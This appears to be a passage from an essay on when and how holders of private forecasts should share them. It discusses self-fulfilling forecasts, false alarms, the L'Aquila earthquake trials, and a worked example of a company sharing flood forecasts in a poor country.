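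In this model, publication therefore does harm only if the public forecast is less precise than what each person already knows. The economist Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that a public body's forecast is rarely that imprecise, and that the model mostly supports openness. A holder with a real predictive advantage knows more than the others, so it can't use Morris and Shin's result to justify withholding its forecast. But it should state how large its errors usually are, and the recipients should keep making their own forecasts. In the procedure Bernard describes, members of the crop board similarly each worked out a figure alone before the group discussed it.

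### Forecasts that change what they predict

A hurricane does not react to its forecast, but drivers do. Suppose 20 per cent of a county's petrol stations would run dry before a storm if nobody predicted a shortage. If someone does, drivers fill up early, and each percentage point in the forecast empties another half a per cent of stations:

percentage that run dry = 20 + 0.5 × percentage forecast

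If no forecast is published, 20 per cent of the fuel stations in this example will run out. Publishing a forecast of 20 per cent makes drivers rush to fill up, and 30 per cent run out. Only a forecast of 40 per cent comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that some forecast will remain correct after publication if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast and the outcome must stay within fixed limits. But publishing the correct forecast here would empty twice as many stations as saying nothing. The holder would do better to tell the fuel suppliers, who can send more tankers.

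In an epidemic, a frightening forecast can prove wrong because people heeded it. Forecasters can avoid some of the blame by stating what the forecast assumes, for example by saying that admissions will double if people keep meeting as often as they do now. This also gives a bad forecaster an excuse, so whoever scores the forecasts should check whether people changed their behaviour.

### False alarms and rival warnings

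Good decisions produce many false alarms. If a town should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is at least 10 per cent, nine out of ten evacuations at exactly that probability will be unnecessary, and residents may stop heeding warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more Americans in areas with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent.

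Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more floods. Stating the probability may work better. In experiments by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people trusted forecasts more and made better decisions when they saw a probability as well as advice. Someone told that there is a one in ten chance of a flood has less reason to feel deceived when none comes.

More forecasters also mean more alarms. If five independent services each raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks, at least one will do so in 23 per cent of those weeks. Residents may follow whichever service confirms their fears or their reluctance to act. Google rightly tells users never to rely on WeatherNext 3 alone and to defer to official warnings, but many people will look at the map without reading the disclaimer. They may also see its storm tracks jump between updates, as Lowry observed before Hurricane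 Lowell.

Silencing rival forecasters would be worse, because the official forecast can be wrong. In 1997 Peru's president could disregard the Geophysical Institute's mistaken rain forecast only because other agencies had published their own. A company that disagrees with the official forecast should call the official forecasters before it publishes. It can then publish its probabilities and leave evacuation advice to the official forecasters.

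### The trials after the L'Aquila earthquake

Officials can also do harm by trying to calm people. In early 2009, many small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting a larger one from radon gas measurements, and an alarm in the nearby town of Sulmona had proved false. On 31 March the national civil protection agency brought a commission of experts to L'Aquila. In a phone call that investigators recorded, the agency's head described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

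That day his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the scientists saw no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. This reasoning was scientifically unsound. Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Families in L'Aquila had long slept outdoors after strong tremors, and relatives of the dead testified that the reassurance had persuaded some victims to stay inside.

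In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk carelessly and giving false reassurance. Scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the seven were not charged with failing to predict one. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

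The case concerned Italian criminal law, so a court elsewhere might decide differently, but it suggests that a forecaster should be especially careful about telling people they are safe. De Bernardinis could truthfully have said that a large earthquake was unlikely but more likely than usual, and families could then have decided where to sleep. A company can't avoid this responsibility by contract alone, because a cap like Google's $500 limits what a user may claim but does not bind a prosecutor or a family that never accepted the terms. Governments that want companies to share forecasts could protect those that report their probabilities honestly, but still hold them responsible for hiding a known fault.

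### When the holder refuses or withdraws

If a company refuses to share its forecast, a government can buy access, build a public model or attach conditions to public help.

Buying the private forecast is the quickest option. The government should pay no more than the value of the extra harm it prevents compared with the best free forecast. The government also needs a record of every past forecast and the right to pass warnings on to neighbouring countries. The risk is that it comes to depend on the company, which can raise its price once the public forecasters have moved to other jobs. The contract can reduce this risk by requiring long notice and placing a copy of the model with a third party, who gives it to the government if the company stops supplying forecasts.

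Building a public model is much cheaper now that a weather service can start from open weights, much as Canada's service started from an open design. The public model will probably trail the best private one by a year or two. If a company's lead comes from its own instruments, a new model won't close the gap, and the government will have to buy the company's readings or install instruments itself.

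WMO rules prevent governments from attaching conditions to core data, but agencies can offer other help. NOAA has a research agreement with the start-up Silurian AI to contribute data and hurricane expertise to improve the company's cyclone model. An agency could make such help conditional on free storm forecasts and a notice period. That would give the agency little power over a hedge fund that doesn't want help. A legal order to hand over a forecast might work against the fund, but only if the government knows the forecast exists.

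Any service that relies on an outside forecast should practise working without it. It could switch the forecast off for a week each year, outside the storm season, to see whether its staff can manage.

### A flood model in a poor country

Suppose a company sells river forecasts in a poor country to two hydropower dams, an insurer and a grain trader. It believes its model beats the national weather service's. For three years it has deposited its forecasts, sealed and dated, with a university, which now scores them against the 12 floods of that period. The comparison also includes the best free forecast, because the weather service could start using it tomorrow.

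| Forecasts three days ahead | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National weather service | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Best free forecast | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.39 |
| Company's forecast | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |

The company's real lead is therefore two floods in three years, not four. That could be luck, but the company's 30 gauges upstream, where nobody else measures the river, are also a good explanation. The lead will probably last until somebody else measures there too.

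Evacuating the villages on the flood plain costs $900,000 and prevents $6 million of harm if a flood comes, so the villages should leave when the probability of a flood exceeds 15 per cent. Catching two more floods in three years, with the same number of false alarms, saves 2 × ($6 million − $0.9 million), which is $10.2 million, or $3.4 million a year. Sending the forecasts to the weather service would cost the company $150,000 a year, mostly for staff to answer the telephone at night. The company's customers would keep paying because they need forecasts of dam inflow and crop losses, which the villages don't need.

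The harm is grave, no other forecast predicts those two floods, the villagers can reach high ground, and sharing costs little. The company therefore owes them a warning. It may ask the government or a donor for the $150,000, but it should not wait for a contract before passing on its first alarm.

Next, the company has to choose what form its release should take. The service has four forecasters and nobody to run a model at night, so it would not use the weights, which would be much less useful without the gauges. A public website could contradict the service's warnings. The company therefore sends the service a live forecast every six hours, giving the probability of a flood in each district, and calls at once if the probability in any district passes 15 per cent. It also sends the water levels from its gauges, so that the forecasters can check the alarm and gradually learn to make their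 own forecasts.

The service gets each forecast one hour before anyone else. This uses one of the 72 hours of lead time and gives the forecasters time to write the warning and send it to local radio stations. The insurer, the grain trader and the relief agencies all receive the forecast at the end of that hour. Officials who see it early agree not to trade grain.

Six of the company's 15 alarms were false, so the service tells the villages beforehand to expect about two in every five alarms to be false. Dam operators may release water early when they read the forecast, which can change the flood. The company therefore states which releases it has assumed and updates the forecast when the operators change their plans.

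Under the contract, the company supplies probabilities and never tells a village that it is safe. The service decides whether to warn. The government agrees not to sue over an honest error, but the company must report a broken gauge or a fault in the model within an hour of finding it. If the company wants to stop supplying forecasts, it must give 12 months' notice, which covers a full rainy season. A regional flood centre keeps a copy of the model in case the company goes bankrupt.

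If nobody at the service answers within an hour, the company calls the disaster agency. If neither has acted after three hours, the company publishes the forecast itself, with the probability and the radio frequency for official advice.

After each rainy season the university scores all three forecasts again. If the best free forecast predicts as many floods as the company's for several seasons, the government can stop paying. The company can then give notice and stop supplying its forecast without leaving the villages worse off.
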